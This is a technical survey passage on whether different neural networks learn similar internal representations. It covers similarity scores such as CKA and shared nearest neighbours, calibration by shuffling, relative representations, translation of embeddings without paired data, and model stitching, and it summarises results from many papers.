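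With k = 10, the highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, meaning that the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

### What unrelated networks would score

On the nearest-neighbour measure, two unrelated representations would score k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs, because each neighbour in one network has that chance of also being a neighbour in the other. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01, however wide the networks are, so a score of 0.16 is well above chance.

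Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA, by contrast, can rise with layer width even when the layers are unrelated. Its numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other, and even unrelated units covary a little in a finite sample. If each unit has variance 1 over n inputs, the squared covariance of an unrelated pair averages 1/(n − 1), so two layers with d and d′ units have an expected total of dd′/(n − 1). After normalization, unrelated layers of width d have a CKA of order d/n, or about d/(n + d) if the units within each layer are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.06 for 64 units and 0.8 for 4,096. The units of real layers are correlated, which lowers these values, but larger models tend to be wider, and this alone can raise their CKA scores.

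Deeper networks can also get higher similarity scores by chance. Researchers seldom know in advance which layers of two networks should match, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 scores, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 50. When Gröger and colleagues simulated networks whose layers contained only random numbers, the highest CKA score rose with the number of layers.

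### Calibrating by shuffling

Their remedy works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the highest. Call it T.
2. Shuffle the second network's inputs, so that the picture of the cat might now be paired with the caption for the bus. Use the same shuffle for all of its layers, and again take the highest score. Repeat this, say, 200 times.
3. Sort the 201 values, including T, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold t. Unrelated networks would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
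4. Report (T − t)/(1 − t), or zero if T is below t.

If the best score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. A perfect score stays at 1. Shuffling preserves each network's width, depth and internal arrangement of the inputs, and destroys only the correspondence between the two networks, so the threshold reflects all influences on the score other than a real relationship between them.

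Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 image–caption pairs as Huh and colleagues had done. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability:

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

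Most of the apparent convergence in CKA and Procrustes distance thus came from width and depth, though the remaining correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are not negligible. The trend in shared neighbours was real. Gröger and colleagues proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are near each other. This claim is weaker, because networks with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but not vice versa.

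Shuffling does not show whether the agreement comes from training or from the networks' design. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored how universal each dimension of a representation is across 162 trained vision models. The average score was 0.196 for trained networks, 0.047 for untrained ones and 0.030 for random noise, so most of the shared structure comes from training.

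### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) pointed out that CKA differs from the nearest-neighbour score in two ways. CKA takes in all pairs of inputs rather than only close ones, and it depends on numerical values rather than only on which inputs are neighbours. Either difference could explain Gröger and colleagues' result.

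To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global score that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. It always has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. For the five pictures, the trees are:

- First network: cat–dog, dog–horse, horse–lorry, lorry–bus.
- Second network: dog–cat, cat–horse, horse–bus, bus–lorry.

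They share cat–dog and lorry–bus, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

In the same kind of test on 204 pairs of models, every pair's trees agreed, after calibration, more than chance would explain, and agreement generally rose with model size. Across the pairs, the tree score had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour score.

However, much of the tree is local. If no distances are tied, it contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the example, they are three of the four links, and the fourth, a long link joining the animals to the vehicles, differs between the two networks. Some of the correlation of 0.968 therefore follows from how the tree is constructed, and the result is only moderate evidence that networks agree on the overall layout.

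The other half of the experiment is more convincing. You and colleagues kept the same neighbours and links, but gave each shared one a weight that depends on how well the networks agree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log D − log D′| / τ),

where D and D′ are the distances in the two networks after rescaling, and τ sets how strict the comparison is. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the nearest-neighbour score kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and the tree score kept 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%.

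Some fall was inevitable because a stricter test always gives a lower score. The more informative result is that the rise with model size also faded, for both neighbours and trees. A study by You and colleagues found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models. A trend is harder to detect once little of the score remains. Still, on balance, larger models seem to agree more about which inputs belong together, while their agreement about how far apart inputs are increases much less.

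### How fine is the agreement?

An input's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 are the closest 1%, but they may not be very close to it. If the collection contains only a dozen dogs, any two networks that recognize dogs will give a dog much the same neighbours. In a collection of millions, one network might place a dog nearest to dogs in the same pose, and the other might place it nearest to dogs of the same breed.

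Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this with DINOv2, a widely used vision model, and the language model OpenLLaMA. With ten neighbours, their score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 inputs to 0.008 among 15 million. When the researchers instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. So vision and language models agree about broad categories but not about fine detail, and what Gröger and colleagues called local agreement was fairly coarse.

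Here too, the measured agreement depends on the choice of score. Koepke and colleagues compared models on a standard set of photographs with long captions. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% with RSA. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA, which is the bias towards high-variance directions that Lampinen and colleagues described.

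Researchers also disagree about whether the trend with capability continues. Koepke and colleagues extended the original test to 55 language models and found that, on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, recent models did not follow the line that fitted the older ones. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues replied in November, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), that the Wikipedia captions partly explained this. Across 21 language models, agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.46 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when they used those captions, and at 0.66 when they used careful human descriptions. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement also correlated with scores on science questions (0.73), but not significantly with scores on mathematical word problems. These results support the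 trend only for coarse agreement, because they again used ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

The result for mathematics suggests a limit on inferring capabilities from such comparisons. Agreement with a vision model seems to track knowledge that both pictures and text reflect, so it probably does not reveal other kinds of skills.

A noisy probe set can even change which of two networks appears closer to a third. Any one caption mentions some things in a picture and omits others, and language models differ in how much their representations depend on such choices. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, the observed CKA equals the CKA between the networks' average representations of each scene, multiplied by a reliability factor for each network. If the image side has a reliability of 1, a language model with an underlying CKA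 of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.5 scores 0.30. One with an underlying CKA of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.8 scores 0.40, so the less similar model appears more similar. Kutlu found a case of this in real models, where a sentence encoder of 22 million weights ranked above every 7-billion-weight language model in the study when single captions were used. After correction, it fell behind the Pythia family of language models on one of the two datasets.

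### Why would networks agree at all?

Huh and colleagues suggested several causes. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. They also gave an idealized argument. Imagine a world of separate events, and a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the dot product of two observations' representations becomes, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

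log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If two events occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information is log 4, or about 1.39, whether a network receives photographs or descriptions of them. Image and text networks whose dot products equal this quantity would therefore arrive at the same table of dot products.

The argument requires each observation to capture its event completely, but real photographs and captions don't. As Huh and colleagues acknowledged, it is hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture.

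In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved a related theorem for networks that learn to give paired inputs similar representations. The theorem assumes that each pair consists of two observations of related scenes, such as two photographs or two captions, and that the scenes are paired in the same way for images as for text. Under these conditions, separately trained networks learn the same representation up to a rotation, provided that training finds the best solution and this solution is unique up to rotation. Ordinary language models instead learn to match the beginning of a text with its continuation. The two parts share an author's style and word choice, which have no counterpart in an image.

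Balestriero and LeCun then trained a text model of 109 million weights on captions paired in the better way. Its nearest-neighbour score with DINOv2 was 0.184, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. The small model can encode text but not write it, so it is not the more capable of the two. A high score can therefore come from the choice of training pairs rather than from capability.

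Data quality is another influence. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, derived a formula for two simple linear networks that learn the same task from separate, noisy samples. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and S the ratio of signal to noise. For α above 1, the correlation between the networks' representations is

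S / (S + 1/(α − 1)).

With S = 1, agreement falls from 0.17 at α = 0.5 to 0.09 at α = 1.1, then rises to 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.91 at α = 11. The first value comes from a different formula, which applies when α is below 1. More data can therefore make networks agree less before it makes them agree more. Umar and Laio saw the same dip in nonlinear networks trained on real data, and found that networks that did better on new examples did not always agree more.

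Good performance doesn't force networks to agree, because the next layer can undo a stretching or mixing of the units. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, used this to show that most of the best solutions for linear networks do not agree. They then proved that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, produces agreement in their model by favouring solutions that match except for rotation and scale.

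### What agreement leaves to compare

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show that they had converged on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the further claim about reality unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If part of a network responds to cats and also to foxes at dusk, correlations cannot settle whether it represents cats, with occasional mistakes, or "cats or foxes at dusk". A second network with the same responses would match the first perfectly, but that match would not settle the question either.

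Agreement also may not be a property of a single network. Ziyin and Chuang describe four networks in which A agrees with B and C agrees with D, but neither A nor B agrees with C or D. In that case, it makes no sense to call A "convergent" without naming the network it agrees with. If all networks agreed, convergence could be treated as a property of each network. Any one of them could then serve as a reference for the rest, and a single comparison would establish a new network's representation, up to the changes that the score ignores.

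But such a comparison would say very little about what sets the new network apart. A simple model makes the problem clear. Suppose each network's representation is a vector of length 1,

√s · c + √(1 − s) · u,

where c is common to all networks, and u belongs to one network and is perpendicular to c and to every other network's u. The dot product of any two networks is then s. If s is 0.5, every network has the same list of similarities to the others: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and so on. The list shows how much the networks have in common. It contains no information about any network's u, however many reference networks one adds.

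Real networks are less uniform than this. Herbst and colleagues found nearest-neighbour scores of around 0.5 even between models of the same kind, which leaves many differences that could distinguish them. Still, if the hypothesis is even roughly right, comparisons will reveal least about the most capable networks, the ones people most want to understand. The weak vision models in Huh and colleagues' study varied more, so their positions relative to others carried more information. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) suggests that if networks mostly mirror the structure of their data, studying them may ultimately amount to studying the data.

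We can learn about u from comparisons only if the reference network shares part of it. An earlier version of the same network, or a network trained on the same unusual data, is more likely to share part of u than a capable network from a different laboratory.

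## Can one network's contents be translated into another's through relations alone?

If two networks arrange the same inputs in much the same way, we should be able to translate one network's activations for an input into the other's. Copying the numbers across doesn't work, because the two networks' coordinates don't correspond. One network may place a sentence at (3, 4) and the other at (−8, 6), but the angle between that sentence and another may still be the same in both.

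Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, built a method on this. They choose a fixed list of inputs a₁, …, aₖ as anchors and run them through both networks. They then describe any other input x by its cosine similarity to each anchor, which is the dot product of the two representations divided by the product of their lengths. If e(x) is a network's representation of x, the relative representation is

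r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ))).

The anchors in a relative representation are inputs, not reference networks, so it is strictly speaking an intrinsic description of a single network. It can still be compared across networks because it contains only relations among inputs.

Suppose the first network places x at (3, 4), anchor a at (1, 0) and anchor b at (0, 2). The cosines between x and the two anchors are 3/(5 × 1) = 0.6 and 8/(5 × 2) = 0.8, so the relative representation of x is (0.6, 0.8). The second network has the same arrangement, turned by 90 degrees and doubled in size, with x at (−8, 6), a at (0, 2) and b at (−4, 0). The cosines are 12/(10 × 2) = 0.6 and 32/(10 × 4) = 0.8, so the relative representation of x is the same.

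If the second network had instead stretched the first axis tenfold, the angles would have changed and the description would be (0.99, 0.13). Shifting the whole space also changes the angles, so the method works best when the representations are centred.

### Swapping encoders without further training

To test the method, Moschella and colleagues trained classifiers on relative representations. They then replaced the encoder, the part that produces the representations, with one the classifier had never been used with. They trained nothing after the swap, whereas ordinary stitching would train a small map between the two parts. For reviews in different languages, the anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy out of 100.

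| Task | Original encoder | New encoder | Original, relative | New, raw activations | New, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | English | Spanish | 90 | 44 | 83 |
| Positive or negative review | English | Japanese | 90 | 49 | 66 |
| Photographs, 20 classes | Transformer | Transformer–convolutional hybrid | 92 | 6 | 81 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | Transformer | Transformer–convolutional hybrid | 79 | 0.1 | 45 |

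With raw activations, the swapped systems did about as well as guessing. Relative representations recovered much of the lost performance, but less for Japanese and for the task with 1,000 classes, which requires finer distinctions. On that task, a convolutional encoder called RexNet scored only 31 with the same Transformer's classifier.

In another experiment, Moschella and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks to classify the nodes of a graph, and compared their relative representations with those of one accurate network. Networks with representations more similar to this reference tended to be more accurate. Over the course of training, similarity and accuracy had a mean correlation of 0.955, excluding networks that never reached 50% accuracy. But all of these networks had the same task, and the researchers had to test the reference first to know that it was accurate.

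### Too few anchors, or the wrong ones

With a as the only anchor, the inputs (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the same description, 0.6. Adding b separates them, since their similarities to b are 0.8 and −0.8. If the second anchor were instead at (100, 1), in almost the same direction as a, the similarities would be 0.608 and 0.592, and a small disagreement between two networks could hide the difference. Even with good anchors, the method loses the length of each representation, so (6, 8) gets the same description as (3, 4).

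In the photograph experiments, the classifier trained on RexNet's output had the largest drop on the 20-class task when the encoder was swapped. Its score fell from 80 to between 53 and 60. RexNet was the only encoder with more units than there were anchors, and Moschella and colleagues took this as a sign that the number of anchors matters.

They mostly picked anchors at random. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, changed both the anchors and the similarity. Each of their anchors is a weighted average of many inputs, with the same weights in every network. Training picks weights that spread the anchors over the data and point them in different directions. In place of the cosine they use

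(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the units vary and how they vary together. This "whitening" gives every direction the same variance. The result keeps information about length and is unaffected by shifts or by any invertible linear map, including the tenfold stretch above. (In practice they smooth Σ slightly, so the invariance is only approximate.)

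With both changes, a classifier trained on a Transformer's representations scored 78 on the 20-class task when given RexNet's, up from 53. A classifier trained on RexNet's raw activations scored 82. Svendsen and colleagues also matched template-generated sentences across four small language models. Their method ranked the right sentence first 82–96% of the time, against at most 10% for random anchors with cosines. Both changes were necessary, since whitening with random anchors often gave lower accuracy than the plain cosine.

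But whitening, like CCA, ignores the relative size of the axes, so it makes translation easier partly by discarding a difference between the networks.

### Finding the pairs from the pattern

Anchors require someone to know which inputs correspond. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, treats such correspondences as the basic ingredient of translation, because they break the symmetry among arbitrary coordinate systems. But sometimes we can find the correspondences from the relations alone, just as we can tell apart the unnamed corners of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 by their distances from each other.

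Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, attempted this with text embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector (its embedding) so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. They took a million embeddings from each of two models. The texts were different, so no embedding had a partner in the other set. Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator F from the first space to the second and a translator G back, both passing through a shared intermediate space. The training objective has four parts:

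- **Adversarial loss.** Other networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translators learn to make this impossible. A similar contest takes place in the shared space.
- **Reconstruction loss.** An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own space should return unchanged.
- **Cycle loss.** Translating there and back should also change nothing, so the loss includes ‖G(F(x)) − x‖².
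- **Pairwise loss.** The dot product between two embeddings should stay the same after translation.

The adversarial and cycle losses can't determine the correct matching by themselves. A translator could satisfy both while sending texts about cooking to where texts about football belong, and vice versa, if the two groups had the same size and shape and G undid the swap. The pairwise loss rules this out if cooking and football relate differently to the other topics.

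Jha and colleagues tested the translators on new texts, with 8,192 candidates for each match. For models from different families, the nearest candidate was the right one 82–100% of the time, compared with 0% for untranslated embeddings. (Some models from the same family needed no translation, because their embeddings already matched almost perfectly.)

The method failed under several conditions. Accuracy for one pair of models fell from 92% to 1% with only 10,000 embeddings from one of them, although 50,000 were enough for 81%. Removing either the cycle loss or the pairwise loss reduced accuracy to 0%. For models from different families, accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% on medical records, which are very unlike the training texts. Training was also unstable, and for two unrelated models only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy.

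Much of this fragility came from the training method. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced it with a procedure that starts by matching a few points, much as one matches the corners of a triangle:

1. Group each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, and compute the similarities between the cluster centres.
2. Find the pairing of centres that makes the two tables of similarities agree best.
3. Use the paired centres as anchors, and provisionally match each embedding with the average of those in the other space that have the most similar relative representations. (Dar combines 30 rounds of clustering to reduce the effect of bad pairings.)
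4. Fit a rotation to these matches, apply it, match again and refit.

With about 52,000 sentences in total, this took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and was right 96–100% of the time. For one pair of models, it occasionally produced a worse solution that was about 90% accurate. The relations among the 20 centres were usually enough to start a nearly perfect translation.

The text models all had similar training objectives, and results are much weaker between images and captions. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) refined Dar's approach and applied it to 21 pairs of vision and language models. On average, 15.4% of the candidates ranked ahead of the right match, compared with 22.3% for Dar's method and 50% for guessing. Vec2vec was close to guessing. For CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images paired with their captions, the figure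 was 0.06%. So translation without pairs finds roughly the right region but seldom the right item, as expected if vision and language models agree only about broad categories. The paper also found that CKA predicted which pairs of models would align well.

### When several matchings fit equally well

Suppose two networks both place a cat and a dog 2 units apart, and a lorry 6 units from each. If the second network's points had no labels, we could still identify the lorry from the distances. But swapping the cat and the dog would leave every distance the same, so we couldn't tell which was which.

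More data doesn't always help identify the correct matching. If nine hues are spaced evenly around a colour circle, nine rotations and nine reflections preserve every distance, so 18 matchings fit perfectly but only one is correct. With 72 evenly spaced hues, 144 matchings fit perfectly. Xu and Kanan (2026) confirmed in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* that more searching doesn't help either. On a simulated ring of nine hues, searching 64 times as much barely changed the average error (0.638 to 0.623), while the same method matched nine irregularly placed points every time.

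They then showed sets of nine colours to 12 vision models and tried to match one half of a layer's units to the other half, so that the right answer was known. Across 93 layers, matchings based on the evenly spaced hues were badly wrong 75% of the time. A set chosen to avoid symmetry, with colours that also differed in saturation and brightness, reduced this to 2%. It also made the networks look much more alike, reducing the median distance between two layers from 0.555 to 0.101. Xu and Kanan attribute much of the earlier difference to instability within each layer, so describing networks by their distances on a very regular probe set can mislead.

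In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) studied networks that process different samples of the same kind of data. They proved that, under their assumptions, there is only one way to match the networks if and only if no rearrangement of the data preserves both the distances and how common each kind of input is, apart from leaving everything in place. In principle, almost any irregularity is enough to make the matching unique, but near-symmetries can still cause errors. For example, photographs of faces are about as common as their mirror images. When Syrota and colleagues aligned pairs of networks trained on celebrity photographs, 28 of 35 attempts succeeded, and the failed attempts matched faces to their mirror images.

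The theorem also requires both networks to assign the same distances to the data, but straight-line distances between activations may differ. These distances had a correlation of only 0.61 between networks trained on the same pictures of clothing with different assumptions about how representations should be distributed. Syrota and colleagues instead measured how much the decoded picture changes on the way from one representation to another. This raised the correlation above 0.97, and their method found the right picture 87% of the time, compared with 7% for the best other method that used no pairs or labels. But it requires access to each network's decoder as well as its activations.

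### Knowing the item without knowing its use

Successful translation shows that the pattern of relations among inputs can determine which items in two networks correspond, but the meaning of those items has to come from another source. Jha and colleagues demonstrated this by attacking a database of embeddings from an unknown model. They translated the embeddings of private emails into the space of a known model and recovered some information about as many as 80% of the emails, depending on the pair of models. This worked because they could run the known model on any text they liked. With two unknown models, they could have matched the embeddings without learning what any email was about.

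A translation also doesn't show what either network does with the items. Two networks could represent loan applications identically but have last layers with opposite signs, so that one approves exactly the applications that the other rejects. The experiments with swapped encoders don't show this either, because the researchers trained the classifiers themselves, and a classifier, like any decoder, may rely on information that the original network never uses.

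## Does joining two networks show that they use the same information?

Stitching uses the late layers of an existing network in place of a specially trained classifier. The usual procedure is:

1. Take two trained networks and choose a layer in each. The sender supplies the layers up to that point, and the receiver supplies the layers after it.
2. Freeze both networks, so that none of their weights can change.
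3. Put a small map, the stitch, between them. It is usually affine, meaning that it turns the sender's activations a into Wa + b, where W is a matrix and b is a fixed shift. (In convolutional image networks, the same W and b apply at every position in the image.)
4. Train only W and b, using examples of the task.
5. Compare the joined network's accuracy on new examples with the receiver's own.

If the receiver scores 92% by itself and the joined network scores 90%, stitching has lowered the score by two percentage points. An affine stitch can undo any reordering, rotation or stretching of the units, so these differences don't lower the score.

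Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. They found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with the image network AlexNet. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, applied the method much more widely. They could stitch two networks with different random starting weights at any layer and lose at most 3 points of accuracy. Stitching networks trained on unlabelled photographs into ordinary ones lowered accuracy by at most 5 points. Stitching could also improve the receiving network. For example, the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 pictures raised the accuracy of one trained on 10,000.

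Bansal and colleagues concluded that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. They named this the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. In their view, two networks of the same design with very different representations would fail to stitch. To check that the stitch wasn't simply learning the task, they tried untrained senders, which did badly, especially at later layers.

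They also argued that stitching is unaffected by differences that don't matter. If someone adds 1,000 random-noise units to a layer, CKA falls, but a stitch can give those units zero weight. In one comparison, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 across layers, while stitching never lowered accuracy by more than 3 points.

However, a successful stitch shows only that the receiver can produce the right answers from the sender's activations, not that both networks use the same information about the picture.

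### Colours in place of digits

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this step with pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on, so a network could identify the digit from either its shape or the colour. The receiver had trained on digits with random background colours, so it had learned to use shape. One of the senders had learned to name the colour and ignore the digit. When they trained the stitch on the original pictures, the joined network did better than the receiver alone at every layer.

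A network trained to name colours might still pass on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain coloured patches and a receiver on greyscale digits, then trained and tested the stitch using only the patches, which contain no digits. The receiver alone scored 99.0% on digits, and the joined network scored 100% on the patches at every layer.

They then repeated the test without a sender. They drew one random vector for each of ten classes, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and fed the copies through a stitch into the network that recognized digits by shape. The resulting accuracy also matched the receiver's own.

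Tests with larger networks gave more mixed results. One network recognized ten bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Another was trained on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs altered so that local texture no longer reveals the object. This forces a network to rely on shape, whereas networks trained on ordinary ImageNet tend to rely on texture. The table shows the joined networks' accuracy in per cent at six points, from the earliest layer to the last.

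| Sender and receiver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ten classes) into birdsong | 15 | 19 | 25 | 46 | 76 | 88 | 78 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 5 | 4 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58 | 59 | 62 | 65 | 70 | 74 | 60 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 11 | 11 | 18 | 30 | 45 | 49 | 76 |

The birdsong result is weak evidence that the two networks use the same information, because the joined network beat the baseline only at the last point. Only one linear layer of the receiver remains there, and it combines with the stitch into a single linear map that training can set almost freely. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, proved that in this situation, with squared error, the stitching error equals the error of the best linear readout from the sender. The 88% therefore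 reflects how well the ImageNet network separates its ten classes, and almost nothing about the birdsong network. The noise result is stronger evidence because it held with several blocks of the receiver still in place.

Stitching failed to separate colour from shape in the original test with coloured digits, which followed the standard procedure. The evidence of failure therefore doesn't come only from the tests with patches, noise and birdsong. Someone might object to those tests because they gave the joined network a different task from the receiver's own, which earlier users of the method did not do.

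### Why clusters are easy to stitch

Smith and colleagues think their stitches worked because the representations formed well-separated clusters, one per class. The stitch then only has to map each cluster to a region that the receiving network already assigns to that class.

Suppose the colour network has ten units, and each colour sets a different unit to 10 and the rest to 0. Let t₀, …, t₉ be the digit network's typical activations for the digits 0 to 9. We can build a perfect stitch by making t₀/10, …, t₉/10 the columns of W and setting b to zero. Red, which is (10, 0, …, 0), becomes t₀, and the receiver outputs "0". Green becomes t₁, and the receiver outputs "1". A noisy red such as (9, 1, 0, …, 0) becomes 0.9t₀ + 0.1t₁, which is much closer to t₀ than to t₁.

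This construction would work equally well with any of the 3,628,800 ways of pairing ten colours with ten digits. Similarly, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to be classified as "8". This also worked, especially at later layers. Because a stitch can map a network's 7s to its own 8s, a successful stitch is poor evidence that two representations have the same content.

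Real layers are less tidy, but they usually have plenty of units. If the sender has 512 units, the stitch has 513 adjustable numbers for each unit of the receiver (512 weights and a shift), and these have to meet only ten conditions, one for each cluster centre. An exact solution exists unless the centres are in a special arrangement, such as three of them on a line. The clusters also have to be tight. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise more widely around each centre, accuracy fell.

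### What the stitch learns to reproduce

All of these experiments trained the stitch on the correct labels alone, an objective known as task loss. There are stricter alternatives. Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, the receiver on its own assigns a 70% probability to "cat" and 30% to "dog".

| Objective | What the stitch must reproduce | Target for this photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | The correct label | Cat: 100% |
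| Soft labels | The receiver's own probabilities | Cat: 70%, dog: 30% |
| Direct matching | The receiver's own activations at the join | One number for each unit |

Early results suggested that task loss is too lenient a test. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined every pair of 16 small image networks at every combination of layers. A late layer of the sender could replace almost any earlier layer of the receiver while accuracy stayed high, even if the two layers were far apart. They suspected that the stitches fed the receiver unusual activations that happened to produce the right answers, but their test of this was inconclusive.

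Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, provided much better evidence. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the layer's normal activations from unfamiliar ones. The joined networks were still very accurate, but the task-loss stitches produced mostly unfamiliar activations, which the detectors could often separate completely from normal ones.

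As a basic check, they also tested whether each measure gives a layer a higher similarity to itself than to any other layer of the same network, as any measure of similarity should. Direct matching, CKA and the other scores they tried passed every time. Task loss passed 64% of the time for a convolutional network and 24% of the time for a small vision Transformer. In the other cases, replacing a layer with a different one gave higher accuracy than "replacing" it with itself.

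Direct matching has the opposite fault, because it also penalizes mismatches that make no difference to the output. If the receiver's later layers ignore a unit, failing to reproduce that unit still counts against the stitch. But a small mismatch does guarantee a good stitch. Let R be the receiver's own mean squared error, A the mean squared distance that remains after the best linear match, and κ the largest factor by which the receiver's late layers can stretch a distance. Insulla and colleagues proved that

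stitching error ≤ (√R + κ√A)².

With R = 0.04, κ = 2 and A = 0.01, the error is at most (0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.16. If A is only 0.0001, the limit falls to 0.048, close to the receiver's own error of 0.04. The remaining distance A depends only on how the units of the two layers vary together, and Insulla and colleagues express it through kernel alignment, a family of scores that includes CKA. Representations that are similar by this measure can therefore be stitched, but those that can be stitched need not be similar. The limit may also be too loose to be useful when the remaining layers stretch distances a lot.

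Researchers disagree about what a failed stitch shows. Balogh and Jelasity accept it as evidence that two layers are functionally different, while Smith and colleagues point out that training may have missed a good stitch. This doubt is reasonable when the stitch is trained on task loss. It matters less for direct matching, because one can calculate exactly the best affine map for a given set of examples.

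### Inputs that the sender can't tell apart

A stricter objective doesn't solve the problem of colour and shape. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a sender on photographs with a coloured pixel that indicated the class, and it did little better than guessing when the pixel was missing. Yet in the deep layers, it scored as highly similar to an ordinary network trained without such pixels under every objective, including direct matching. In the pictures used for stitching, the pixel for "cat" always appeared with a cat, so the stitch could again map one network's clusters onto the other's.

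Their solution is to train the stitch on pictures that the sender confuses with real ones:

1. Take a photograph, start a second picture from random noise, and adjust its pixels until the sender's activations for the two are almost equal.
2. Train the stitch on such pictures. The target is the receiver's own response to the artificial picture.
3. Test the joined network on ordinary pictures, and measure how well its predictions agree with the receiver's.

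If the sender relies on the telltale pixel, the artificial picture must contain the pixel but need not contain a cat. Without a cat in the picture, the receiver responds differently than it would to a real photograph of one, so the stitch learns the wrong target and fails on real photographs. If both networks rely on the same features, the artificial picture will contain the features the receiver needs. This method can't use task loss, because the label would still be "cat" however the receiver responded to the picture.

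Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into the same receiver: the receiver itself, a network with different starting weights, one trained with self-supervision, and the one that relied on the pixel. With the new method, agreement fell more sharply for each successive sender, and it quickly dropped to chance for the last. The method also mostly stopped the stitch from using clues that neither network had encountered in training.

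The new method also showed clear differences between ordinary networks and robust ones, which are trained on deliberately misleading pictures, and it found that robust networks were most similar to each other. Standard stitching had suggested that ordinary and robust networks were similar.

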